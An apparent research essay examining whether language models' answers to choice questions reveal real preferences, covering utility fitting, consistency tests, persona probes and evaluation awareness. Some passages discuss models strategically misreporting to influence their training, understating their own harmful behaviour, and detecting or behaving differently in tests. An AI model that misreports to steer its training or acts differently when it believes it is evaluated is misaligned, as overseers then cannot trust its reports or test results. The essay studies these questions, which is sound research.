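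Hypothetical and real choices can be the same on average but respond differently when the experiment changes. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, separates the effect of payment on people's answers from its effect on how those answers respond to a change. When Charles Holt and Susan Laury (2002) multiplied real prizes by 20 or more, people became much more cautious in choosing between gambles, but their choices hardly changed when the multiplied prizes were imaginary. The hypothetical answers therefore poorly predicted how people react as real stakes rise.

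The real choices in these comparisons are also imperfect evidence of how people ordinarily behave. Haghani and colleagues counted the kinds of evidence economists had used to check hypothetical choice experiments. Economists used another experiment with at least some real consequences in 39 cases, and behaviour that researchers observed without influencing it in only seven. Hu told Crane that he is somewhat sceptical of "real" spending in experiments, because the participants are still in a classroom, even if it is set up as a shop. People may spend differently in an experiment than in an ordinary shop because they know an economist is watching.

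Even ordinary market behaviour can be a poor guide to what people value. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) discusses the common practice of estimating what people would pay for a longer life from the extra wages in dangerous jobs. These estimates can mislead because the jobs differ in other ways that affect pay, the people who take them may care less about danger than most, and few people can judge a small change in the risk of death. Someone may also believe that life is priceless and still forget to fasten a seat belt. An economist who looked only at the seat belt would put a low value on that person's life, which the person could reasonably dispute.

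Nobody can buy a whole life, so no market could show which lives people prefer. Abdel Haq and colleagues therefore asked people directly. They wrote 28 life stories, varied details such as income and age at death, and showed Americans two at a time, asking "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" For questions like this, a stated preference is the better evidence and may be the only evidence, but its accuracy is harder to check because there is no market choice to compare it with.

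Abdel Haq and colleagues then gave the same pairs to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and prompted it to choose as a person would. Two people who read the same pair agreed 61 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.22. The correlation between a person's choice and the model's was 0.33, or 0.36 when the model could reason first. The researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86 to 92 per cent of pairs. Its answers were therefore good evidence of what people say they prefer, but they aren't evidence that the model would prefer one of these lives for itself, and the researchers don't claim they are.

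### Which causes need a purse, a body or a reputation

A shopper may exaggerate what she would spend because she ignores her bank balance. A language model has no income to ignore, so it cannot exaggerate for that reason. It also has no budget to limit its later choices, unless someone gives it an account and makes it pay. The Quebec comparison gives some reason to trust people's hypothetical answers about how one feature ranks against another. It is unknown whether the same holds for a model's answers about two outcomes. The people in Quebec had preferences about real trees that could guide their answers whether or not they had to pay, and a model may have no such preferences.

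The hot-cold gap, at least as psychologists describe it in people, depends on having a body. Someone who has just eaten misjudges how hungry she will be, and someone reading about electric shocks isn't in the room with the person who will receive them. A model has no body, but FeldmanHall's vague descriptions may have a closer counterpart. A one-line question gives a model much less text to respond to than a real task does, and its answer may change for that reason alone.

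A model has no reputation among neighbours to protect, and it usually answers each question without seeing its other answers, so it has none to be consistent with. But post-training can have a similar effect to concern for reputation if it makes generous-sounding replies more likely. The model could then give the answer that makes it look good, even if no desire to please anyone played a part at the time.

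A model could misreport on purpose without having money or a body, but only if it represents its answer as something that could affect an outcome, such as how its developers train it next, and favours one outcome over the other. A model could also be uncertain about its own tastes if nothing in its training settled how it would choose between two unfamiliar tasks. Asking it how sure it is would be an easy check, but a researcher would first have to find out whether its reported confidence is related to what it later chooses.

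A model might also acquire hypothetical bias by copying it. People have written much more about what they would pay, give up or refuse to do than about what they did when they faced the choice. A model that learned from this writing could reproduce the exaggeration very accurately, as GPT-5.4 reproduced people's choices between lives, even if none of the causes of the bias in people applied to it. Economists measured the bias in people by dividing what people said they would pay by what they actually paid. To make a similar comparison for a model, they would first need a choice in which the model had something to give up.

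## What a model is choosing when it answers

A language model's answer to the question about poverty and the kayak does not bring about either outcome, so the model's menu consists of two replies, "A" and "B", plus refusal if we count it. Buchanan and Foster define the menu this way in their experiments, as a set of label tokens such as "A" and "B" that stand for investments with different returns and risks. They found that moving an investment to another place in the list can change the value a model attaches to it, so the label a model returns depends partly on factors unrelated to the investment.

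### The value of an outcome and the value of an answer

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the model values things and gives whichever answer is worth more to it. Call the two outcomes $a$ and $b$, assume that one of them will happen, and write $V(a)$ and $V(b)$ for their values to the model. The model believes that $a$ has probability $p_A$ if it answers "A" and $p_B$ if it answers "B". Giving an answer may also have some value of its own, whatever happens afterwards, which we can write as $s(A)$ or $s(B)$. The answer "A" is then worth

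$$p_A V(a) + (1-p_A)V(b) + s(A)$$

and the answer "B" is worth

$$p_B V(a) + (1-p_B)V(b) + s(B).$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$(p_A-p_B)\,(V(a)-V(b)) + s(A)-s(B).$$

The model answers "A" if this is positive and "B" if it is negative. The quantity $p_A-p_B$ is the effect that the model believes its answer has. If it believes that its answer changes nothing, $p_A$ equals $p_B$, so the first term is zero and only $s(A)-s(B)$ remains, however much the values of the outcomes differ. The same holds if it is possible that neither outcome comes about, because each value is then multiplied by the change the answer makes to that outcome's probability, which the model believes is zero.

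Suppose the model values $a$ at 0 and $b$ at 10, and that answering "A" is in itself worth 1 more than answering "B". The expected value of answering "A" minus that of answering "B" is then $1-10(p_A-p_B)$. The last column of the table gives the result of a softmax at temperature 1, with this difference as the gap between the two logits.

| Believed effect of the answer | Value of "A" minus value of "B" | Better answer | How often the model answers "A" |
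|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | A | 73% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | A | 62% |
| 0.1 | 0 | Either | 50% |
| 0.2 | −1 | B | 27% |
| 1 | −9 | B | 0.01% |

The better answer changes from "A" to "B" once the believed effect passes 0.1. A researcher who asks the question with no consequence attached to the answer sees "A" in 73 per cent of runs and fits a utility to $a$ that is 1 higher than the utility of $b$, but the model values $b$ more than $a$ by 10. Asking a thousand more times would make the researcher more confident of the wrong ranking.

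Carson and Groves concluded that any chance of influencing the result gives a survey respondent reason to answer truthfully. That follows if $s(A)$ equals $s(B)$. If they differ, the respondent must believe the answer affects the result enough for the outcomes to outweigh that difference.

The formula doesn't require the model to calculate anything. $s$ can stand for whatever raises one letter's logit relative to the other's, apart from the model's predictions about what will happen next.

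### What could make one answer worth giving

The instruction to respond with only "A" or "B" adds the same amount to $s(A)$ and $s(B)$, because both letters obey it. It can therefore explain why the model returns a letter, but not which letter. Other instructions favour one option. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, asked models to choose between safe and risky options in realistic situations, such as planting a traditional crop or an experimental one. In some situations, most of the variation between wordings came from adding a sentence stating that the model's goal was to maximise the quantity in question.

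A model may also treat the question as an exercise with a correct solution. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a 50 per cent chance of 20 tokens (here an invented currency) or a sure amount between 5 and 15. Judging by the models' choices, the gamble was worth about 7.6 sure tokens to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and about 9.5 to GPT-5.6. On the experiment's scale of whole tokens, 9.5 counts as taking whichever option pays more on average. The newer models also gave steadier answers when the researchers changed the wording or the order. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that these models increasingly work out the average payoff and pick the larger number. We would expect steady answers from any model that can do this calculation, whether or not it wants tokens, because rephrasing the question doesn't change the result. But the calculation can't fully explain the answers, because GPT-5.6 became more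 cautious as the researchers raised the gamble's average payoff from $10 to $10 million.

A model may also be choosing the answer that people approve of. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) cites earlier work in which models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 shifted towards desirable personality traits once they had seen enough questions to infer that they were being assessed. Swapping the options averages out a bias towards the letter "A", but it doesn't remove the influence of approval, because people approve of a fall in poverty whichever letter it is given. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, instead paired personality statements that sound about equally desirable. A researcher could do the same with outcomes by comparing a kayak with a horse instead of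 with a fall in poverty.

It is often hard to tell whether a model is answering sincerely or giving an approved answer. Mikaelson and colleagues told models that they were AI systems choosing between two sets of rules. One let the model make 14 in every 100 decisions without human review. The other gave it an even chance of making 80 or 10, an average of 45. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose the 14, and said that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake and that nobody should win trust on a coin flip. We would equally expect this explanation from a model that puts little value on autonomy or from one whose training made modest answers about autonomy more likely.

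The answer may also continue a familiar kind of text. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, a prompt about two currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana. The prompt said that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and gave similar examples. This is no evidence that people like Tenits better, since anyone would take 28 coins over 26 of the same value. The models were then asked for their own preferences between a lottery and a sure sum, and they were more likely to take the sure sum if it was in Tenits. The effect was about as strong as when the prompt described people accepting fewer coins to get the currency they liked. The models seem to have continued the wording "prefer Tenits" in their own answers.

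The model also answers as some character, normally the Assistant. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), models chose between pairs of 32 qualities that an assistant might develop. Moral qualities and self-understanding ranked highest and self-esteem lowest. The paper treats these choices as stated preferences of the Assistant persona, which seems right, since an assistant that ranked its own self-esteem first would fit the role poorly.

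In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma-3-27B choose which of two tasks to complete, fitted utilities to its choices, and found a pattern in its internal activity that predicted those utilities. When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, its preferences had a weak negative correlation with the Assistant's (−0.15), but the same pattern still influenced its choices. Strengthening the pattern for one task and weakening it for the other raised the chance that the model would choose the first task from about 5 to about 95 per cent, averaged over six characters. Different characters therefore have different preferences but seem to share part of the mechanism for choosing. This is some of the better evidence that a model's choices depend on an evaluation of the options and don't only copy the wording of the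 prompt. However, the pattern also separates true statements from false ones, so it may represent something broader than preference.

### When an idle answer can still be informative

An answer can still be informative when nothing follows from it. People often tell a stranger truthfully which of two films they preferred, even though they gain nothing by it. Developers train models to be honest, and this training might make the answer "A" more attractive when the model values $a$ more, in which case $s$ tracks $V$.

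To put this into the formula, let honesty contribute $k(V(a)-V(b))$ to $s(A)-s(B)$, and let $r$ stand for all the other influences. The difference between the answers becomes

$$(p_A-p_B+k)\,(V(a)-V(b)) + r.$$

Honesty therefore affects the model's answer as much as a believed effect of size $k$ would. In the earlier example, with $r=1$ and $k=0.3$, when the model expects its answer to change nothing, the difference is $-10\times 0.3+1=-2$, and it correctly answers "B". If $k$ is below 0.1, it still answers "A". The reply is sound if $k$ is large enough, but we can't determine $k$ from the model's answers to the same questions.

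Measuring $k$ requires a preference that researchers know from another source. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) installed such preferences. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights for five features, such as ceiling height. They then trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without stating the weights. In separate conversations, the models made new choices and reported how heavily they weighed each feature. The reported weights correlated with the weights behind the choices at about 0.5. For models without this training, the correlation was close to zero, so common sense about flats can't explain the result. Further training on accurate reports for half of the decision-makers raised the correlation to about 0.75 for the other half.

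*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the possibility that the training also stored a fact, such as "Macbeth likes high ceilings", which the model later retrieves without monitoring how it decides. Such a report would still be informative while the stored fact matched the model's choices, but the two can stop matching. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, trained models on records of their own behaviour. This improved the models' predictions of that behaviour but also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they behaved before the training.

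*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) therefore requires a report to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model does, and grounded, meaning that it arises from the process that produces the behaviour. The researchers repeated the training on Qwen3-32B and saved copies of the model along the way. In an early copy, the choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the installed weights, but the reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the choices. In a later copy, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models of the same family learned to choose just as well but never learned to report accurately. The researchers then estimated how much each part of the trained parameters contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two sets of estimates were more alike in 32 faithful models than in 32 unfaithful ones, with average similarities of 0.34 and 0.08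 on a scale where 1 means identical. Researchers can use this comparison to look for a shared cause of choices and reports without relying on the content of the reports.

These experiments show that $k$ can be well above zero, but the choices in them were also answers, since nobody received a flat or a washing machine. Strictly, the reports tracked the weights behind other answers that had no consequences. If approval or imitation shaped those answers, an accurate report would describe that influence.

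*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' reports with choices that had a consequence for them. Models rated how motivated they were to do various tasks, and in separate sessions they picked one of two tasks and had to carry it out. Where a model chose consistently, it rated the task it picked 12 points higher on average. Blandfort and Pawar got less encouraging results when they asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.04. When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24, but their predictions about capable AI agents in general did just as well, at 0.28. The models also understated harmful behaviour when asked about themselves.

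For a model, predicting how often it will give in to a user is different from saying which outcome it prefers, so this evidence doesn't settle the size of $k$ for poverty and kayaks. It does show that, in a convincing test, a model's answers would have to predict its own behaviour better than they predict other models' behaviour. The answers should also change when researchers change the underlying preference. Researchers could try this with Gilg and colleagues' method, by strengthening the internal pattern for one outcome and checking whether the model's idle answers changed along with its choices of task.

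### A tool call is also text

One objection is that a language model only ever emits text. When a model working as an agent sends an email, it writes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format, and software reads the tool call and sends the message. According to the objection, if the tool call counts as a choice, then so does answering "A" to a choice question, and if answering "A" doesn't count, a model never chooses anything.

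A model produces the same kind of output when it gives an idle answer and when it makes a tool call, but the two differ in their consequences. A person makes the same hand movement when she signs a cheque and when she tries out a pen on a napkin, but only the cheque costs her money. Similarly, answering with a letter commits a model to a job only if the model then has to do the job, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

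Formatting an answer as a tool call doesn't guarantee that it has consequences, either. Researchers who test how agents behave often build a simulated workplace, where an agent that tries to send an email gets a plausible confirmation but the software delivers nothing. These tool calls have as little effect on the outside world as picking a lettered option in a survey.

If the email goes out, the model brought that about, whatever it believed. But whether the model expects the email to go out determines $p_A-p_B$, and therefore whether its values had any influence on what it did, which is Hausman's point about belief applied to a model. Bostyn's participants thought the shocks to the mice were real, so pressing the button was evidence about what they valued. When a model sends a real email but takes the whole exchange for a simulation, sending it is not evidence about what the model values.

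### What the model takes the situation to be

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each came from a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked test transcript gets a higher rating than a randomly picked real one, so guessing scores 0.5. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model in Needham's study scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Li and colleagues tested twelve newer models on a different set of transcripts and found scores between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's other models.

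A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, and its own remarks are a poor guide to whether it has. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent of tests and the earlier Opus 4.5 only 12.5 per cent, yet Opus 4.6 brought up the subject unprompted in 2.3 per cent of conversations, compared with 11 per cent for Opus 4.5. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish tests from real conversations using the internal activity of each of six open models, although at least 93.9 per cent of the replies gave no hint that the model had noticed.

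Donnelly and colleagues also trained an open model to add a section sign (§) to its reply whenever it classified a prompt as a test. The model added the sign for 90.8 per cent of questions from a standard multiple-choice exam, 7.7 per cent of real users' messages, and none of a set of scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave. These results partly reflect the examples they trained it on. Still, a bare request to choose A or B looks much more like an exam question than a typical user's message, so a model could easily classify it as a test.

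More realistic prompts may not solve this. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many high-stakes tasks are probably not yet part of models' ordinary use. A model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, however convincing the rest of the setup is. It could suspect one for the same reason when someone offers it control over global poverty.

The evidence that models behave differently when they believe they are being tested is mixed. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) finds that telling models they were being evaluated moved three kinds of behaviour in the direction that looks safer. Donnelly and colleagues cite other work in which adding remarks about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removing them, had little effect on its answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds only a weak link between detecting a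 test and behaving differently in it, though it examines behaviour in depth for only one model.

Researchers have also varied the consequences described in the prompt. Mikaelson and colleagues added a few sentences to their token gamble, explaining that the final number of tokens would decide how many extra processors the model received, how strongly someone would steer it towards helpful behaviour, or how much money a person got. Eight of nine models changed their choices, nearly always towards the sure amount. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the same decision with and without a description of the consequences on 84 per cent of moral dilemmas, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so on 88 per cent. Some of the differences on the remaining dilemmas may be random variation between runs.

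These results don't show that the models thought the consequences were real. Mikaelson and colleagues didn't try to convince them of that and take no position on whether a model treats any of their tasks as real. The extra sentences may have raised $p_A-p_B$, or they may have changed $s$ because caution sounds more fitting when someone's money is at stake.

It is also not obvious which belief a researcher should want the model to have. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave well because it thinks it is in a test, or badly because it thinks that nothing in a simulation matters. Preference questions have a similar problem. A model that thinks its answer has no effect has no reason to weigh the outcomes, but it also has nothing to gain by misreporting, so any honesty it learned in training may decide the answer. A model that thinks its answer has an effect has reason to weigh the outcomes,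 but it may also answer strategically. Suppose the model that values $b$ at 10 and $a$ at 0 believes that developers will work against whatever it asks for, so that answering "B" makes $b$ less likely by 0.2. Then $p_A-p_B$ is −0.2, the difference between the answers is $2+1=3$, and the model answers "A" because it wants $b$.

The formula suggests a way to separate the outcomes from everything else. A researcher could hold the two options fixed and vary only the stated chance that the answer takes effect. If the model in the table believes what it reads, the log of the odds that it answers "A" is 1 when the effect is zero and −1 when the effect is 0.2. Dividing the change of −2 by 0.2 gives −10, which is $V(a)-V(b)$, and $s$ drops out because it is the same in both cases. This works only if the model believes the sentence about the chance and that sentence does not itself alter $s$. A model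 that assumes every version is a test may treat the effect as zero throughout. Its answers would then stay the same, and the researcher could mistake this for indifference between the outcomes.

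## Whether a model's answers form one consistent set of preferences

A model whose answers had nothing to do with the outcomes would probably contradict itself, for example by choosing a kayak over a horse, the horse over $10, and the $10 over the kayak. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models they tested almost never contradicted themselves in this way, and that a single list of utilities predicted most of their answers. They take this as evidence that models have values. Researchers using other questions have since not always found the same consistency.

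### A utility for each of 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues describe each outcome with two numbers: $\mu$, its average utility, and $\sigma^2$, which measures how much that utility varies from one occasion to the next. Their formula treats the model as drawing a utility for each of two outcomes from a bell curve and picking the outcome with the higher draw. To find how often it picks $x$ over $y$, divide the gap between the two averages by the spread of the difference between the draws:

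$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The probability of picking $x$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. This is a Thurstonian random utility model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. If both variances are 1 and a model picks the fall in poverty over the kayak in 19 runs out of 20, the average utility of the fall in poverty is about 2.3 higher than that of the kayak.

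The researchers first asked about a random set of pairs and used the answers to estimate a utility for each outcome. They then asked about more pairs, focusing on outcomes with similar utilities. This should make the answers harder to fit than those from a random sample, which would include more easy choices, such as $500,000 over $10, that almost any model would make.

Larger models were more decisive, picking the same outcome more often across repetitions and orders. They also produced fewer cycles. A model that picked either outcome in each pair with equal probability would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers to three pairs are cycles. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1 per cent of triples. Mazeika and colleagues then fitted utilities to some of the answers and used them to predict the rest, and the predictions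 became more accurate as models grew. A prediction counted as correct if it named the outcome that the model picked more often, so accuracy measures the direction of a preference and not its strength.

The result holds for newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven of them, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, on outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The average accuracy across 28 fits was 94.4 per cent, and the lowest was 88.9 per cent.

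Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. They could also predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity, and did so more accurately for larger models. They conclude that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense" and do more than repeat biases from the training text.

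Some of these values look alarming. To compare lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve to each model's answers about $N$ people from country $X$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The ratio depends heavily on $a$, which measures how much the answers respond to the number of people. When $a$ is small, even a slight preference between countries produces a large ratio. Suppose $a$ is 0.2 for both countries and every variance is 1. A ratio of ten to one then corresponds to a utility difference of $0.2 \ln 10$, or 0.46, and a model with that difference would pick one Japanese life over one American life in only 63 per cent of runs.

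### The dispute over forced choice

The prompt gives a model no way to reject the question. Critics of the study pointed out that a person forced to choose between two states of the world might think the premise flawed, or prefer to do nothing, but pick one anyway. Her answer could have almost no connection with what she would do if she really faced the choice.

Mazeika and colleagues defend forced choice by interpreting a near-even split as indifference, as they did in the car example. They tested this by fitting utilities with and without averaging answers over both orders of the options. The utilities fitted to the averaged data predicted held-out answers markedly better.

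Defenders of the study added that answers given only because the prompt demanded them would be less consistent. The critics replied that the answers might be consistent in this narrow setting but not carry over to others, such as a long conversation or a job done for a user. There is evidence against part of this worry. GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when the questions followed long stretches of software engineering text, when the researchers translated them into six other languages, or when the options were labeled "Red" and "Blue" instead of "A" and "B". But a model that splits its answers evenly between two options could be indifferent between them or could be rejecting the question, and the split alone doesn't show which.

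Averaging choice frequencies over the two option orders can also hide a preference. Suppose a model favours outcome $x$ by 1 on the logit scale and the letter "A" by 3. When $x$ is option A, the logit gap in favour of $x$ is 4, and the model picks it 98 per cent of the time. When $x$ is option B, the gap is −2, and the model picks it 12 per cent of the time. The average is 55 per cent, which looks close to indifference, although without the letter bias the model would pick $x$ 73 per cent of the time. Buchanan and Foster avoid this problem by averaging the logit gaps instead, which here gives 1, the model's preference for $x$.

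The bias towards a letter can be very strong. Buchanan and Foster asked models to choose between two identical investment portfolios. Nine of their twelve models gave one of the two letters more than 95 per cent of the time on average. They consider this harmless, because the investor gets the same portfolio either way. Their correction works if the bias adds the same amount to the gap whichever option is listed first, but it may not do so on harder questions.

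### How averaging can create a ranking

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short stories in which someone violated a moral principle, such as fairness or loyalty, and asked which violation was worse. The stories came in six levels of severity, and they presented each pair in both orders. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order changed how a model ranked the principles, or whether its answers formed a ranking at all. In one set of Grok's answers, the reversal moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad.

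Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over severity and order. The averages gave four of the five models a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this ranking matched none of the twelve sets of answers used to compute it.

An invented example shows how this can happen.

| Choice | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
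|---|---|---|---|
| x over y | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| y over z | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| x over z | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the original order, the model usually picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. In the reversed order, it usually picks y over x, z over y, and x over z. Averaging the two orders ranks x above y and y above z, but the model doesn't follow that ranking in either order.

This weakens one argument for averaging. Mazeika and colleagues treat the better fit of averaged data as evidence that same-letter answers express indifference, but averaging could also improve the fit by making inconsistent answers look consistent. Their rankings are probably more reliable than those in the moral experiment, because they found that order effects become rare in larger models and they combined two orders of the same question, whereas Wasson and colleagues also combined different stories. Fitting utilities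 to each order separately and comparing the two lists would test more directly whether averaging hides inconsistency.

### Tests with the economists' axioms

In a 2023 experiment, Yiting Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budget problems about risk, time, sharing and food, and its answers came close to satisfying GARP. Andrews accepts that the test was demanding enough for its purpose, but notes that it used only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets. With more goods, a model's answers could contradict each other in more ways, and models, unlike people, can answer thousands of such questions cheaply.

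Andrews proposes tests that don't require researchers to know any correct answers, and they can train the model to raise its efficiency index towards 1. If the model's answer changes when they reword a problem, any resulting contradiction counts against it. Andrews stresses that a model can pass the tests and still be maximising a terrible utility function.

Buchanan and Foster tested several axioms on portfolios described by an expected return and a level of risk. Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and eleven of the twelve ranked more than 95 per cent of the tested triples consistently. The strength of their preferences was much less stable. Adding a third portfolio that is clearly worse than both originals should not affect the odds of picking one original over the other. For Google's Gemma 4, the average score on this test corresponded to the odds changing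 by a factor of about 15. A fitted utility is supposed to capture the strength of preferences as well as their order, so this is a serious failure even if the ranking is consistent.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a violation. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) treats an answer that changes with the order of the options as a failure of completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. Mazeika and colleagues record the same behaviour as indifference, which the axiom allows. A model that always answers "A" can therefore fail the first study's test and pass the second's.

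### More of a good thing

If someone prefers a modest improvement in a hospital over a new museum, she should also prefer a large improvement in the hospital over the museum. Ajayi and colleagues built a test on this idea. They took 100 outcomes from the original list and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, for seven versions in all. They then paired each version with 30 other outcomes. A model should pick a stronger version over a given alternative at least as often as it picks a weaker one.

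On average, models kept to this order along the whole ladder in 59.5 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 80.1 per cent, when it could reason first. A model with only pre-training had a rate of 10.1 per cent. When the models had to choose between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the higher one about 97 per cent of the time, so they could distinguish better steps from worse ones.

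Larger models weren't clearly better. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 kept the order in 41.3 per cent of cases, Mini, a smaller version, in 54.1 per cent and Nano, the smallest, in 25.3 per cent. With reasoning, the figures were 58.6, 74.3 and 58.2 per cent. The subject also mattered, as Opus 4.6 with reasoning was right in every case about life and species but in only 47 per cent of those about religion.

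The test is severe, because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. A model that picks one step over the museum 95 per cent of the time and the next step up 90 per cent of the time fails, even though it prefers both to the museum. The Thurstonian formula allows such a dip if the higher step has a larger variance. However, Ajayi and colleagues report that most frequencies were near 0 or 1, which suggests that many of the dips were outright reversals. They also found a clear upward trend in most of the data, so the fitted utilities seem to describe a real tendency. But philosophers often argue, as Ajayi and colleagues note, that such representations "come cheap", and a good fit to one list of outcomes is weak evidence that the preferences extend sensibly to slightly different ones.

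### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people often choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, yet put a higher price on the unlikely one. Language models do this too. In a 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview chose between gambles in some sessions and named a selling price for each gamble in others.

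Choices and prices implied different rankings 48.4 per cent of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7 per cent at the highest. Most of these disagreements followed the human pattern, with the model choosing the safer gamble but pricing the riskier one higher. Random variation alone would produce some disagreement, but even if we match the recorded choices and prices so that they agree as often as possible, they still conflict 34.2 per cent of the time at the lowest settings and 27.1 per cent at the highest. The models' answers were rarely inconsistent when one gamble was plainly better than the other, so the models weren't simply failing to compare gambles.

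Economists have explained some of the human reversals by the way experimenters pay their subjects. That explanation doesn't apply to the models, because nobody paid them. A question about price may direct attention to the size of the prize, while a choice may direct it to the chance of winning. Models may also have learned the pattern from accounts of the human experiments. Whatever the cause, the researcher gets a different ranking when she asks the model to pick a lettered option than when she asks it for a price.

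Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a related problem when models estimated what a person would pay. If she would pay $300 for a kayak and $200 for a canoe, she should be indifferent between keeping the kayak and swapping it for the canoe plus $100. The models' estimates were not consistent in this way, and the researchers conclude that no single utility function can summarise them faithfully. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so the result is only indirect evidence about their own. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) instead infers prices from models' choices, and finds that the prices vary widely across paraphrases of the questions.

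The format of the reply affects the results even when the question is always a choice. In another experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between pairs of tasks, which included writing a poem, designing a deadly virus and doing nothing. The researcher set the rating of doing nothing at zero and calculated ratings for the rest. The models replied either in their own words or in a fixed format that accepted only one of the two tasks. Each task's rating had the same sign in both formats, but the sizes differed, for some tasks by more than sampling error could explain. When they could reply freely, the models often refused to choose between two tasks with low ratings, whereas the fixed format made them pick one, which then counted as a preference.

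### Whose ranking it is

Tests of consistency assume that all the answers come from one agent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the classical theory has a single agent choosing from explicit budgets, while tests on language models use the prompt in place of the budget. The prompt can also change who is choosing, so Andrews recommends giving the model one fixed role in each batch of questions, and cites a 2025 experiment in which assigning expert roles made a model's budget choices less consistent.

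*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an early report on the project by Gilg and colleagues, shows that a prompt can greatly change a model's measured preferences. The researchers measured the preferences of Google's Gemma-3-27B between tasks several times under the same conditions, and the fitted utilities correlated at 0.94. When they added instructions that gave the model a new taste, such as a passion for cheese, the utilities correlated with the original ones at only 0.11.

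Gilg and colleagues recorded Gemma's activity at the end of each task's prompt and fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of that activity, to the task's utility. This gave them the internal pattern they used to steer Gemma's choices. On new tasks, the probe's output correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for a larger Qwen model.

If a model usually picks mathematics, a probe could predict many of its choices by detecting the subject of a task, without measuring any evaluation. The researchers therefore kept the tasks fixed and changed the persona. They gave Gemma replies that carried out either a harmful request or a harmless one on the same subject. On average, the probe scored the harmless replies 4.52 higher under the ordinary Assistant persona, but scored the harmful ones 1.15 higher under an evil persona. A comparison probe, which used a separate model's encoding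 of the same text, still scored the harmless replies higher. The activity the probe measures therefore seems to depend on what the current persona favours and not just on the subject.

The same probe, trained only on the Assistant, predicted the evil persona's utilities weakly, with a correlation of 0.24. The Assistant's own utilities were a worse predictor, with a slightly negative correlation. But on Qwen, a probe trained on the Assistant was almost useless for a version of the model that the researchers had trained to be sadistic, and a probe trained on the sadistic version was almost useless for the Assistant. The researchers found no clear sign of preferences that stay the same under every persona.

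This is reasonable evidence that the Assistant has a fairly stable ranking of tasks, but it doesn't show that the underlying model has one. Pooling answers from several personas would be like adding up the votes of people who disagree. The total might favour one option without describing any one persona's preferences.

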